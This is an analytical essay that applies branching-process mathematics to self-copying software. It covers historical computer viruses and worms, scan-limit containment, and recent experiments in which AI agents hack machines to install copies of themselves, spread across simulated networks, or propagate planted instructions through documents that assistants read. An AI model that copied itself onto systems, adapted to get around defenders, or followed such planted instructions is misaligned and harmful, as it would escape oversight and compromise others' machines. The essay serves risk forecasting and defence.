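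A population with limited room will still die out eventually. Jagers and Zuyev (2020), in *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct*, prove this under two conditions. The population must not tend to grow when it is above capacity, and the chance that the next event is a single death must never fall below some positive minimum. The population then keeps returning below capacity, and each time there is a small but fixed chance that an unbroken run of deaths wipes it out. So although Watson's argument was wrong, his conclusion that every surname disappears is correct in a world with limited room.

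Eventual extinction can take a very long time. If copying and removal rates are steady, R = 2 when the pool of machines is empty, and attempts to copy onto occupied machines fail, the population settles at about half the pool. With 50 machines, it lasts about 11,000 times as long as an average copy, and with 100 machines, about 120 million times as long. If a copy runs for a day on average, that is roughly 30 years and 330,000 years. Populations with a lower initial R die out much sooner, as *Extinction in a self-regulating population with demographic and environmental noise* (2008) also found. At R = 1.2, a population would need more than 1,000 machines to last as long as one with 100 machines at R = 2.

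A long plateau gives a lineage many chances to adapt. A population of 1,000 copies that replaces itself for 1,000 generations makes a million new copies, and each could carry a change that gives it access to more hardware or gets it around a patch. A measured R of one is therefore poor evidence that the danger has passed.

Those enormous lifetimes depend on copies failing separately. *Stochastic models of population extinction*, a review by Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), explains that when chance events affect each copy independently, the average time to extinction grows exponentially with capacity. When strong chance events affect all copies together, it can grow only as a power of capacity, so doubling the hardware might only double the lifetime. They caution that this power law is well established only for populations with R close to one. A failure that stops every copy at once limits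 the average lifetime regardless of capacity. If each generation has a 1% chance of a patch that does this, the population lasts at most 100 generations on average, whether it occupies fifty machines or fifty million.

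## Did earlier self-copying programs behave as the theory says?

Computer viruses and worms have the longest real-world record of any self-copying software. A virus spreads when people share infected disks or files, while a worm spreads between networked computers without human help.

### Viruses on floppy disks

In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White at IBM modelled computer viruses with two rates. Each day, an infected computer has some chance of infecting another one (the virus's birth rate) and some chance that its user finds and removes the virus (its death rate). This is the earlier case of steady copying with removal, so R is the birth rate divided by the death rate. If R is above one, a virus that starts on one computer dies out with probability 1/R. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) wrote in *Computer Viruses* that a virus above this threshold has a chance to spread, but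 "it may die out before it spreads much". In one of their simulations the birth rate was five times the death rate, so one in five such viruses would die out by chance.

IBM also recorded every virus incident among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies, for six years. By 1995 there were thousands of known viruses for DOS, the standard PC operating system, but fewer than 10% of them had appeared in a real incident. Ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents in the latest year of data. About a hundred others caused the rest, and most of those appeared only once.

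Early extinction by chance was probably not the main cause of these figures. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) attributes the pattern partly to many viruses having R below one. The list of the most common viruses supports this explanation. All of the top ten were boot viruses, which infect the part of a disk that starts the computer, although only about 10% of known viruses were of this type. If every virus had had the same R, the chance of all ten being boot viruses would have been about one in ten billion.

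White and colleagues traced the difference to Microsoft Windows. Viruses that infected program files often stopped Windows from starting, so users had to get rid of them, while most boot viruses let Windows run normally. The Jerusalem virus, which infected files, was among the most common in 1990 but caused only five incidents in 1994. Its R had fallen even though its code was the same. Many other known viruses had rarely been seen outside researchers' collections and may never have had a real chance to spread, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of the chance of take-off.

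Even the successful viruses took months or years to become widespread. Kephart and White argued that this was because people swap disks mostly with the same few partners, so a virus keeps arriving at computers that already have it. Press reports had suggested a doubling every two or three months. Solomon wrote in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses* that such figures tended to come from fitting an exponential curve to two points, one of them an arbitrary date when a single copy of a single virus supposedly existed.

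Incident counts could also be misleading. In early 1992, news reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on up to millions of computers on 6 March. IBM's reports of all viruses rose sharply in the two weeks before that date because many people were checking their machines.

### The two versions of Code Red

The Code Red outbreak of July 2001 was close to a controlled experiment, because the worm had two versions with almost the same code. The first appeared on 12 July. It picked its targets with a random number generator that, according to CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, started from the same value on every machine. Each new copy therefore tried the same addresses as the copy before it, and found mostly machines that were already infected or could not be infected. This version never infected many machines, according to Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002)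 in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*. The second version, which began to spread on 19 July, started the generator from a different value on each machine. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 machines infected by it in about 13 hours.

A laboratory that released one copy of each version on an uninfected network would have measured about the same offspring count for both. The difference begins with the second generation. In the first version, a small programming error made later copies try addresses that the founder had already tried, so their offspring counts were close to zero. This violated the basic model's assumption that every copy draws from the same offspring distribution.

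A similar error did much less harm to Slammer, a worm that attacked database servers in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that a faulty random number generator limited many copies to part of the internet. But the generator's starting value differed between machines, so together the copies covered the whole internet. The first Code Red was crippled because all its copies missed the same parts.

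The second Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July, as programmed. But a few infected machines with inaccurate clocks kept it alive until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread again. These copies were enough to restart the outbreak, and Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red* reports about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of that day.

### How well the mean-growth curve fitted

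Staniford and colleagues described the July outbreak with one equation. If *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, then

d*a*/d*t* = K*a*(1 − *a*),

where K is the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start. The factor 1 − *a* accounts for scans wasted on machines that already have the worm. They fitted K at 1.8, which means a doubling time of about 23 minutes. Moore, Shannon and Brown plotted their own counts against the same model with K at 1.6, or 26 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* gives 37 minutes for Code Red without explaining the difference. All of them agree on the shape: exponential growth for several hours, then a levelling off as uninfected machines ran out.

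The solution has a second constant, T, the time at which half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Chance differences in early growth change only T. If a worm has twice as many copies as expected after its first hour, the later curve has the same shape but runs 23 minutes ahead. Staniford and colleagues could estimate T only from the outbreak. The equation describes a worm that is already established, and it allows no chance of failure because any positive *a* grows.

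Slammer's growth rate can be estimated from its scanning rate and the number of vulnerable machines. Each copy sent about 4,000 scans per second on average during early growth. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one scan in 57,000 would succeed. A copy would then find a new victim every 14 seconds, and the population would double every ten seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The true number of vulnerable machines was probably above 75,000, which would bring the estimate closer to the measurement.

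Growth abruptly left this curve after about three minutes, when total scanning levelled off at about 55 million scans per second. Only 14,000 copies could have produced that many at the early rate, but the copies had filled the network links and were competing for bandwidth. Slammer still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, but a forecaster using the early doubling time would have expected it to finish in under three minutes.

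### A worm as a branching process

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005 report; 2008 journal article) argues that curves like this are unsuitable for the first phase of an outbreak, when few machines are infected and chance matters most. It uses a Galton–Watson process instead.

Suppose each infected machine scans M random addresses before it stops, and a share *p* of all addresses belongs to vulnerable machines. Early in the outbreak *p* hardly changes, so the number of machines each one infects is binomial, with M tries and a chance *p* at each. Its mean is R = M*p*, and extinction is certain if and only if M is at most 1/*p*. For Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, 1/*p* is 11,930 scans. For Slammer, with an assumed 120,000, it is 35,791.

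Their defence therefore limits how many different addresses each machine can contact over a long period, such as a month. A machine that reaches the limit goes offline until someone has checked it for infection. Nobody needs to recognise the worm in advance, and scanning slowly does not help the worm, because the limit applies to the total number of addresses, not the rate. Ordinary users would rarely notice the limit. In a 30-day record of 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

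Sellke and colleagues also calculated how many machines a worm would infect before it died out. Because *p* is tiny, the offspring count is almost exactly Poisson. If the outbreak starts with *a* infected machines, the chance that it ends with *n* in total is

P(*n*) = (*a*/*n*) × e^(−R*n*) × (R*n*)^(*n* − *a*) ÷ (*n* − *a*)!

which is the Borel distribution extended to several founders. For Code Red with ten founders, the results are:

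| Scan limit per machine | R | Average total | Total not exceeded with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 17 | 27 |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | 27 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 62 | 150 |

They also report that with a limit of 10,000, the total stays below 360 machines, or 0.1% of the vulnerable population, with probability 0.99. That is cautious, since their formula puts the probability at about 0.999 and reaches 0.99 near 230 machines. Their variance formula omits a factor of R, so it slightly overstates the spread. At their rounded R of 0.83, the standard deviation should be about 41 machines rather than the 45 they give.

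In 1,000 simulated outbreaks with the 10,000 limit, the totals closely matched the formula. Two of the plotted runs had identical settings, yet one ended with 55 infected machines and the other with about 300. The chance of a total of 300 or more is about 1 in 400. A mean-growth curve would have given the same prediction for both runs.

The theory passes this test in simulation. The real worms hardly tested its prediction about early extinction, because nothing limited their scans. At six scans per second, the rate Sellke and colleagues used, a Code Red copy would reach 11,930 scans, the threshold for an R of one, in 33 minutes. A Slammer copy would reach its own threshold in about nine seconds. Defenders would have had to stop the average copy within those times to hold R at one. A Code Red copy that scanned an uninfected internet for ten hours would average 18 successors, and its chance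 of having none would be less than one in 50 million. With an R that high, take-off is practically certain, and a forecaster needs little beyond the mean.

Wang, Chen and Chen (2010), in *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure*, studied the family trees that worms leave behind. About half of infected machines never infect another, and over 98% infect five or fewer. The average is just under one, as in any large outbreak that has ended. Early victims infected many machines, but later ones had nothing left to infect. Averaging over the whole tree would give an R of about one for Code Red, however fast it spread at first.

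### Networks with very uneven connections

Code Red and Slammer could contact any address directly, but viruses on disks or in email follow links between people, and some people have far more links than others. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*, showed that this unevenness can remove the threshold.

They began from a puzzle in the virus records. Surviving viruses tended to persist for a long time at a low level. In the ordinary model, that happens only if R is just above one, and it would be an odd coincidence for so many viruses to sit there. Their model adds a network. An infected machine passes the virus along each of its links at some rate and its owner cleans it at another, after which it can catch the virus again. The *spread rate* is the first rate divided by the second, and the virus can persist if the spread rate exceeds roughly

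(average number of links) ÷ (average squared number of links).

If the number of links follows a power law with infinite variance, the denominator grows without limit as the network gets larger, and the threshold falls to zero. Any virus could then persist, however weakly it spreads. At low spread rates it would infect only a very small share of machines, as in the puzzle.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that more uneven reproduction never helps a lineage to survive, because that proof holds R fixed, while uneven connections can raise R, as in the networks of Leskelä and Ngo. To see both effects, suppose that a copy has a 5% chance of passing along each link and that each machine can catch it only once, as in the kind of model that Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié analysed for worms. In one network, every machine has four links. A copy arrives through one of them and has three left,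 so R is 0.15 and every lineage dies out quickly.

In a second network, 99% of machines have three links and 1% are hubs with 103, so the average is still four. But a copy that follows a random link reaches a hub 26% of the time, because 26% of link ends are at hubs. The average number of onward links is therefore 27.75, and R is 1.39. Take-off is now possible, as Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani would predict.

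A lineage that starts on a randomly chosen machine in the second network still has only a 2.7% chance of take-off, compared with 50% for a Poisson lineage with the same R. At an equal mean, the uneven network makes take-off much less likely, but the hubs also raised the mean ninefold. Forecasters who hold R fixed will therefore disagree with those who hold the chance per link fixed about whether unevenness is dangerous, and both can be right. The chance of take-off also depends heavily on where the lineage starts. It is 53% from a hub and 2.2% from an ordinary machine.

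The usual reply to the vanishing threshold is that real networks are finite. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani themselves found in 2002 that a limit on the number of links restores a threshold, though often a very low one. Suppose that the share of machines with more than *x* links is *x*^(−1.5), and that the best-connected machine has about as many links as expected for the network's size. In a network of a thousand machines, that machine has 100 links and the threshold spread rate is about 0.1. With a million machines, it has 10,000 links and the threshold is about 0.01. If administrators capped every machine at 100 links, the threshold would stay near 0.1 in a network of any size. A finite network therefore still has a threshold, but a forecaster who used only the average number of links would put it far too high.

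### From worms to AI copies

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. R is still the number of attempts multiplied by the chance *p* that each succeeds, and a limit below 1/*p* attempts still forces extinction. Code Red needed about 12,000 random scans per victim, so a limit of 10,000 could stop it without harming ordinary users. But an AI agent that chose its targets and succeeded one time in ten would have to be held below ten attempts, which might be hard to count because they might not look alike. Sellke and colleagues restricted their results to worms that scan uniformly at random. The unrelated worm CodeRedII already did better than random scanning by mostly trying addresses near its own. If vulnerable machines were ten times as common among those addresses, the limit would fall to about 1,200 scans, and the busiest machine in the Berkeley record contacted more than three times that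 many addresses.

The two kinds of AI copying described at the start differ in how much data has to be copied. Slammer fitted in 376 bytes, Code Red in about 4 kilobytes and the Nimda worm of 2001 in about 60. An agent's instruction and memory files are in the same range, at around 50 kilobytes, but a terabyte of weights is far larger. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, and the receiving machine also needs hardware that can run the model. A lineage that carried its weights would therefore have generations of hours or days on ordinary connections, which would give people time to respond. With Slammer, many sites began to block its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

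If R stays the same, a longer generation time gives defenders more time to respond without changing *q*. It may well lower R too, because a copy that needs a day to reproduce can be found during that day. The famous worms had an R so far above one that early extinction hardly mattered. They therefore offer little guidance about a slow AI lineage on scarce hardware, whose R could be much closer to one, where the offspring distribution matters most.

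Worms also could not repair themselves. The first Code Red kept repeating the same useless scans until somebody released a corrected version a week later. An AI copy might detect that all its attempts were failing and choose different targets. If so, a low R in an early version would be less reassuring than it was for a worm, as the discussion of adaptation before extinction explains.

Survivor bias also affects the historical record, which is missing most of the failures. CAIDA's monitors watched one in every 256 internet addresses. If the first copy of a worm had made 10,000 random scans and then stopped, about 39 of them would have reached those addresses. But between 100 and 600 other machines were probing the same addresses in any two-hour period, so nobody would have had a reason to single it out. The first Code Red is on record largely because security researchers received logs of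 its attacks and analyzed the program, and because its successor made it famous. IBM's virus statistics do include failures, but nobody knows how many of those viruses were ever released. Without a count of introductions, neither record can show how often self-copying software dies out by chance.

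## What have experiments with AI systems shown about the spread of outcomes?

Researchers who release an AI system in a laboratory know how many lineages they started, so they can count the lineages that failed, which are missing from the records of worms and viruses. They need many separate releases to estimate the extinction probability *q*, and the number of successors of every copy to estimate the offspring distribution. Most researchers so far have asked the easier question of whether an AI system can copy itself at all.

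RepliBench tested self-replication skills one at a time in 2025. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. A score of 50% with ten tries can reflect a much lower success rate per try, since a 7% chance on each of ten independent tries gives about an even chance of at least one success. The tasks were also separate, so the results don't link one copy to the next.

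### From a success rate to R

In May 2026 Air and colleagues published tests of the whole sequence, in which an agent on one machine had to break into a second machine and install a working model there. The second machine had a single easy security flaw and no defences. The Qwen models installed their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models installed those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

| Model doing the copying | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures | Attempts per copy needed for R above one, counting refusals |
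|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 19 |

Air and colleagues report the rates in the second column, which leave out refusals. That makes sense for measuring skill, but a copy that refuses to replicate has no successors, so an offspring count should include it as a zero. This matters most for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which refused in 62% of its runs.

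None of these percentages is an R. Suppose that every copy in a lineage succeeded at Opus 4.6's rate of 81%. With one attempt per copy, R would be 0.81 and every lineage would die out. With two independent attempts, R would be 1.61. A copy's line would then end only if each attempt either failed or started a line that later died out, so

*q* = (7/36 + (29/36)*q*)².

The smaller solution is (7/29)², so if each copy gets two attempts, the probability of extinction is about 0.06 and the probability of take-off is about 0.94. Extinction is certain if each copy gets only one attempt at the same success rate.

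*q* also depends on whether the attempts are independent. If a copy's two targets run the same software, both attempts might succeed together or fail together. R would still be 1.61, but *q* would be 7/29, or 0.24, four times as high as with independent attempts. Sampling error adds uncertainty because there were only 36 runs. The 95% range for the success rate is about 65% to 90%, which gives a *q* between 0.01 and 0.29 if the two attempts are independent.

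In the actual experiment, a lineage founded by Opus 4.6 would do much worse than this, because its successors would be Qwen models with a 19% success rate. If every copy had two attempts, Opus would make 1.6 copies on average, but each Qwen copy would make only 0.38. Extinction would be certain, after an average of 2.6 Qwen copies in total. With six attempts each, the fewest that would bring their R above one, the Qwen copies would have an R of 1.15, but a lineage started by one of them would still have a *q* of 0.71.

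Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At those rates, all three steps would succeed in a row about once in a thousand tries. The falling rates may not mean that the copies were getting worse, since each target had a different kind of flaw. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and copied itself through three further machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the test while the last copy was still able to continue.

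This run shows that a copy can have descendants three generations later, which a success rate for a single step can't show. It doesn't help to estimate R, because the researchers gave each copy one target, so no copy could have more than one successor. It is also little help in estimating *q*, because a chain of three steps would still succeed one time in 27 if each step had a one-in-three chance of success, as this model had against the first target.

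The size of the weights could lower R outside the laboratory. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic.

### Fifteen releases on a network of 33 machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, came closer to the experiment a branching-process theorist would want. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into a simulated company network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Any new agent it installed could attack further machines.

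On average, the agents gained control of 23.1 machines and installed working agents on 20.4 of them, give or take 3.2. Chains of copying averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached a seventh. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but 88% of successful takeovers led to a working new agent. The agents made up for failed attempts by trying again, often from a different machine.

If the 3.2 is a standard deviation, every run must have reached at least nine machines, because a single lower result among 15 would have made it larger than 3.2. In that case, none of the 15 lineages died out early, but 15 successes out of 15 are still compatible with a *q* of up to 0.18 at the 95% confidence level.

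Early extinction would have been surprising, because every machine on the network had at least one flaw that the agent could exploit, every machine could reach every other, and nobody removed any agents. With steady copying and no removal, *q* is zero. The experiment therefore measured how far a lineage spreads in a week with no defenders. Guan and colleagues say that their results do not cover finding rare targets in a well-defended network or surviving active monitoring.

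The small variation between runs, with a standard deviation in reach of only 16% of the average, also results from the setting. In an unlimited network, the sizes of surviving lineages with Poisson offspring and R = 2 would have a standard deviation of about 77% of their average. With 33 machines, a lucky lineage soon runs out of easy targets and an unlucky one catches up, so after a week the differences mostly reflect which of the difficult machines remained uncompromised. A forecaster who used 16% as the uncertainty for a release on the open internet would be far too confident.

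R is harder to estimate, because a finished tree always averages just under one installation per agent, as the infection trees of computer worms do. In Guan and colleagues' runs, the average tree had 20.4 installations by 21.4 agents, including the first, or 0.95 per agent. A useful estimate would use only the agents that started while most of the network was still free. Guan and colleagues publish the tree for every run, so others can count those agents' successors.

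Those counts would still need careful interpretation, because the agents did not act independently. They shared stolen passwords and reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine. Most also relied on a model running on another machine, because only five of the 33 machines were designated as having a GPU. In the main runs, the models actually ran on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. The researchers separately tested whether an agent could install a complete copy with its own model, and this succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. If only self-sufficient agents count as copies, no run could have produced more than five.

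The agents sometimes rewrote their own code after a failed attempt, so a repaired agent might have a higher R than its parent. But the agents spread slowly, which favours defenders. They took about five days to reach half the network because attacking each machine required hundreds of calls to the model.

### Small models on household devices

Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI company Anthropic, asked in October 2026 whether a lineage could do without datacentre hardware. They set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices and started a worm on one. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*) and seven in the fifth (华尔街见闻, 2026, *Claude团队又搞事*). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps separately but made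 mistakes when they had to combine them.

Five trials without an early failure are compatible with a *q* of up to 0.45. The trials constrain R even less, because any worm that fills the eight-machine network makes seven installations, an average of 0.875 per machine.

It is also doubtful whether the eight devices held copies in the sense used here. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 was too large for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. It installed a model with 8 billion parameters on the devices. Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread, so the trials tested the steps of copying without producing an independent lineage.

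In a broader objection, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and he argued that it still failed to demonstrate self-replication. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. They call the results an upper bound because the machines required no login, and Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

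Kurtzer's objection is a good reason not to treat eight machines out of eight as a forecast for real devices. It applies less to another part of the work, in which a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Missing passwords don't make that task easier, and ordinary worms cannot reason their way around unfamiliar hardware.

The most important result for branching theory is that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If setup is the only step that can fail and every copy gets two independent attempts, R is 0.9 at a 45% success rate, which makes extinction certain, and 1.68 at 84%, which makes *q* about 0.04. A lineage whose founder succeeds at 45% and whose later copies all succeed at 84% has a 32% chance of dying out, nearly all of it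 from the founder failing twice. A laboratory that tested only first-generation copies would measure an R of 0.9 and wrongly conclude that the system could not sustain itself.

Zhou and Freeman also forecast that small models should match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The doubling time of days quoted earlier doesn't determine *q*. A population doubles about every three days if R is 2 and a generation takes three days, but also if R is 1.1 and a generation takes ten hours. With Poisson offspring, *q* is 0.20 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

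An attempt at copying could plausibly take days because the hardware is slow. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. If one attempt took 100,000 tokens of reasoning, which is only a guess, it would last about three days. Because the 15 boxes together run a single system, a lineage of this kind would have to capture 15 devices for each new copy, and a count of infected devices would overstate the number of copies fifteenfold.

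### Planted instructions in shared documents

The most detailed data on unequal spread come from an experiment in which instructions spread rather than model weights. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, researchers planted instructions in documents shared among simulated office workers and friends. Each person had an AI assistant with a private memory. An assistant that read a planted document might store the instructions and later write them into other documents, which other people's assistants would then read. In the main experiments, an outside server helped keep the wording intact.

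The researchers built three groups of people and tested four models on each, for a total of 12 large runs. Each run had 30 assistants, lasted up to 60 time steps, and began with three planted documents, each held by a different assistant. The logs recorded who read what, so the researchers could usually work out which assistant had infected which.

Across the 12 runs, 318 assistants became infected. Of these, 53% infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of the infections that the researchers could trace. Luck alone would produce some of this concentration. If the number infected by each assistant followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.9, about the highest average possible over these 318 assistants, 41% would infect no others and the top 20% would cause about 53% of infections. The top 20%'s observed share of 69% should be compared with this 53%, rather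 than with the 20% they would cause if every assistant infected the same number.

The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each had the most readers for its documents in its run. Well-connected assistants were no easier to infect, though. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected and 92% of the rest eventually caught the instructions. This supports the earlier expectation that unequal offspring counts among AI copies would come mainly from unequal opportunities.

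A single document could affect the spread more than the assistant that wrote it. In one run, a document written at step 5 infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants infected through them accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections.

### R and *k* by model

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports an R for each model, based on assistants infected in the first 15 steps, when most others were still uninfected. It also reports a dispersion *k*. The fifth column below is the result of putting both into the equation for *q* at a given *k*.

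| Model | R | Assistants used to estimate R | *k* | *q* from R and *k* | *q* if offspring were Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 19 | above 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 30 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 29 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 25 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Kimi has the highest R and Luna the lowest, but according to these figures a lineage is more likely to die out in Kimi assistants (*q* = 0.68) than in Luna assistants (*q* = 0.56). No Luna assistant infected more than three others, so Luna's infections were spread as evenly as chance allows. Kimi's average depended heavily on a few assistants. If the fitted values are right, a forecaster who ranked the two models by R alone would wrongly conclude that a single introduction is more likely to take off in Kimi.

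The 12 large runs offer a way to check those values. With three independent introductions, a run fails to produce an outbreak with probability *q*³. For Luna that is 17%, for GPT-OSS 23%, for Kimi 31% and for DeepSeek 35%. The chance that all three runs of a model produce an outbreak is then 56% for Luna, 46% for GPT-OSS, 32% for Kimi and 27% for DeepSeek. Multiplying these gives about 2% for all 12 runs. Yet all 12 had an outbreak, and even the smallest reached 60% of the assistants. (The 2% is slightly too low, because a lineage that is going to die out could occasionally infect many assistants first.)

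If the number of offspring had followed a Poisson distribution with the same values of R, the chance of the observed 12 outbreaks would have been about 41%, roughly 18 times the chance with the unequal spread. This suggests that the main problem is the fitted *k*, or combining it with these values of R.

A second set of runs supports the same conclusion. The researchers tested each model in 36 smaller groups of 3 to 12 assistants, with only one planted document per group, and measured how often the instructions infected a first assistant but spread no further. The fitted values also predict this frequency, since it is roughly the chance that an infected assistant infects nobody.

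| Model | Chance of stopping after the first infection, predicted from R and *k* | Observed in the small groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45% | 7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49% | 14% |

The prediction fits Luna well, the only model with no excess inequality, but is far too high for the other three. The small groups differed from the large ones, and more than one assistant may sometimes have read the planted document directly. But the small runs were also shorter, which should have caused more chains to stop early.

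These runs also reverse the ranking of Luna and Kimi. When introductions that infected nobody are included, 43% of Luna's introductions failed to reach a second link in the chain, compared with 33% of Kimi's. The arithmetic shows that a higher mean can go with a higher chance of extinction, but this experiment isn't evidence that this happened with Kimi.

### Why the fitted values predict too many failures

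One cause is that the researchers combined early and late infections. An assistant infected near the end of a run usually infected nobody, because it had little time left and few uninfected neighbours. R excludes these late cases, but *k* appears to include them. For all four models together, *k* is 0.79. With that *k* and a mean of 0.9, the average over all infected assistants, the negative binomial distribution predicts that 55% infect nobody, close to the observed 53%. The pooled *k* therefore describes the whole outbreak, whereas the extinction probability depends on the first few generations, when an assistant's chance of infecting nobody should be lower.

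Late infections don't explain all of the inequality. Among assistants infected by step 30, about 20 steps before the end, 43% still infected nobody and the top 20% still caused 62% of infections. But many of these assistants also had fewer and fewer uninfected assistants left to infect. Between steps 16 and 30, R was already below one for every model, and only 0.41 for Kimi.

The fitted distribution may also have the wrong shape. In a negative binomial distribution, a small *k* produces both very large counts and many zeros, so very large counts can be common only if zeros are too. Real spread need not follow this rule. The earlier Pareto example had a heavy tail, but only 31% of its copies made no successors. Kimi's early infections can't have been Poisson-distributed, since an assistant that infects 19 others would be almost impossible with a mean of 2.12. But a few assistants could have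 infected many others while a large majority infected at least one, and *q* would then be much lower than 0.68.

A planted document could still spread the instructions after its original assistant failed to take them up. In one DeepSeek run, two of the three original assistants never took up the instructions from their own documents. One of those documents stayed in circulation, and three other assistants read it and became infected. They and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the 28 infections in that run. Without that document, the run would probably have been one of the missing failures. But a second reader took up the instructions from a planted document in only one other run, so this can explain only a small part of the discrepancy.

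Infected documents that persisted also let lineages resume after long gaps, including one of 23 steps in a GPT-OSS run. A better model would count infected documents as well as infected assistants, and treat a lineage as over only when neither could cause further infections.

The samples are also small, with each R estimated from 19 to 30 early infections. For Kimi, one assistant that infected 19 others accounts for more than a third of the offspring counted, and without it R would be 1.42 instead of 2.12. The fitted distribution implies a standard error of about 0.76 for Kimi's R and 0.26 for Luna's, so the experiment doesn't establish that Kimi's R was higher than Luna's or rule out an R below one for either.

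The 12 runs were not independent, because all four models started from the same three assistants in each group. The researchers chose assistants that were far apart in the sharing network. If those starting points happened to be good ones, every model benefited, so the 2% result is less surprising than it would be from 12 independent runs.

A single lineage caused more than half of the infections in 10 of the 12 runs, with a median of 73%. That would fit a high *q*, under which a run with three introductions would usually have one success and two failures. But it would also happen if all three lineages could have spread widely and one got ahead, because few of the 30 assistants would soon be left to infect. Researchers would need many runs with one planted document in a much larger group to tell the two explanations apart.

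### What the instructions ask for

Most of the planted instructions were harmless, such as a false belief about the user's favourite drink. When the researchers repeated the small-group tests with instructions that threatened security, fewer lineages got started. For Luna, the share of lineages that infected at least one assistant fell from 80% to 56%, and the share that reached a second link fell from 57% to 33%. For DeepSeek, the share that reached a second link fell only from 93% to 89%. An R measured with harmless instructions could therefore be too high for dangerous ones, by an amount that depends on the model.

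The outside server also made a difference. In a separate test of the smaller model DeepSeek-V4-Flash without the server, assistants that had stored the instructions left them out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first link and about 65% at the second and third. Zhou and Freeman found the opposite with notes, which made later copies more successful. In both experiments the chance of success changed between generations, so an R measured on the first generation would have been wrong for later ones.

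## When is the mean the right number to use?

A forecaster who wants to know whether a lineage can last at all needs only the mean, R. In the basic model, every lineage dies out if R is below one and has a chance of lasting if R is above one, whatever the offspring distribution.

Defenders can try to bring R, the mean number of successors per copy, below one without knowing *k*, which describes how unevenly copies reproduce. They must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of successors, which means more than half at R = 2 and more than three quarters at R = 4. The scan limit that Sellke and colleagues proposed for worms is a target of this kind. Setting it requires an estimate of how common vulnerable machines are, but not of *k*.

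The mean also predicts well once a lineage is large. A single copy with R = 2 and *k* = 0.1 makes two successors on average, but the standard deviation is 6.5, so the mean poorly predicts how many that copy will make. A thousand such copies make 2,000 successors on average, with a standard deviation of about 205, or 10% of the mean. With Poisson offspring, the standard deviation would be about 2% of the mean.

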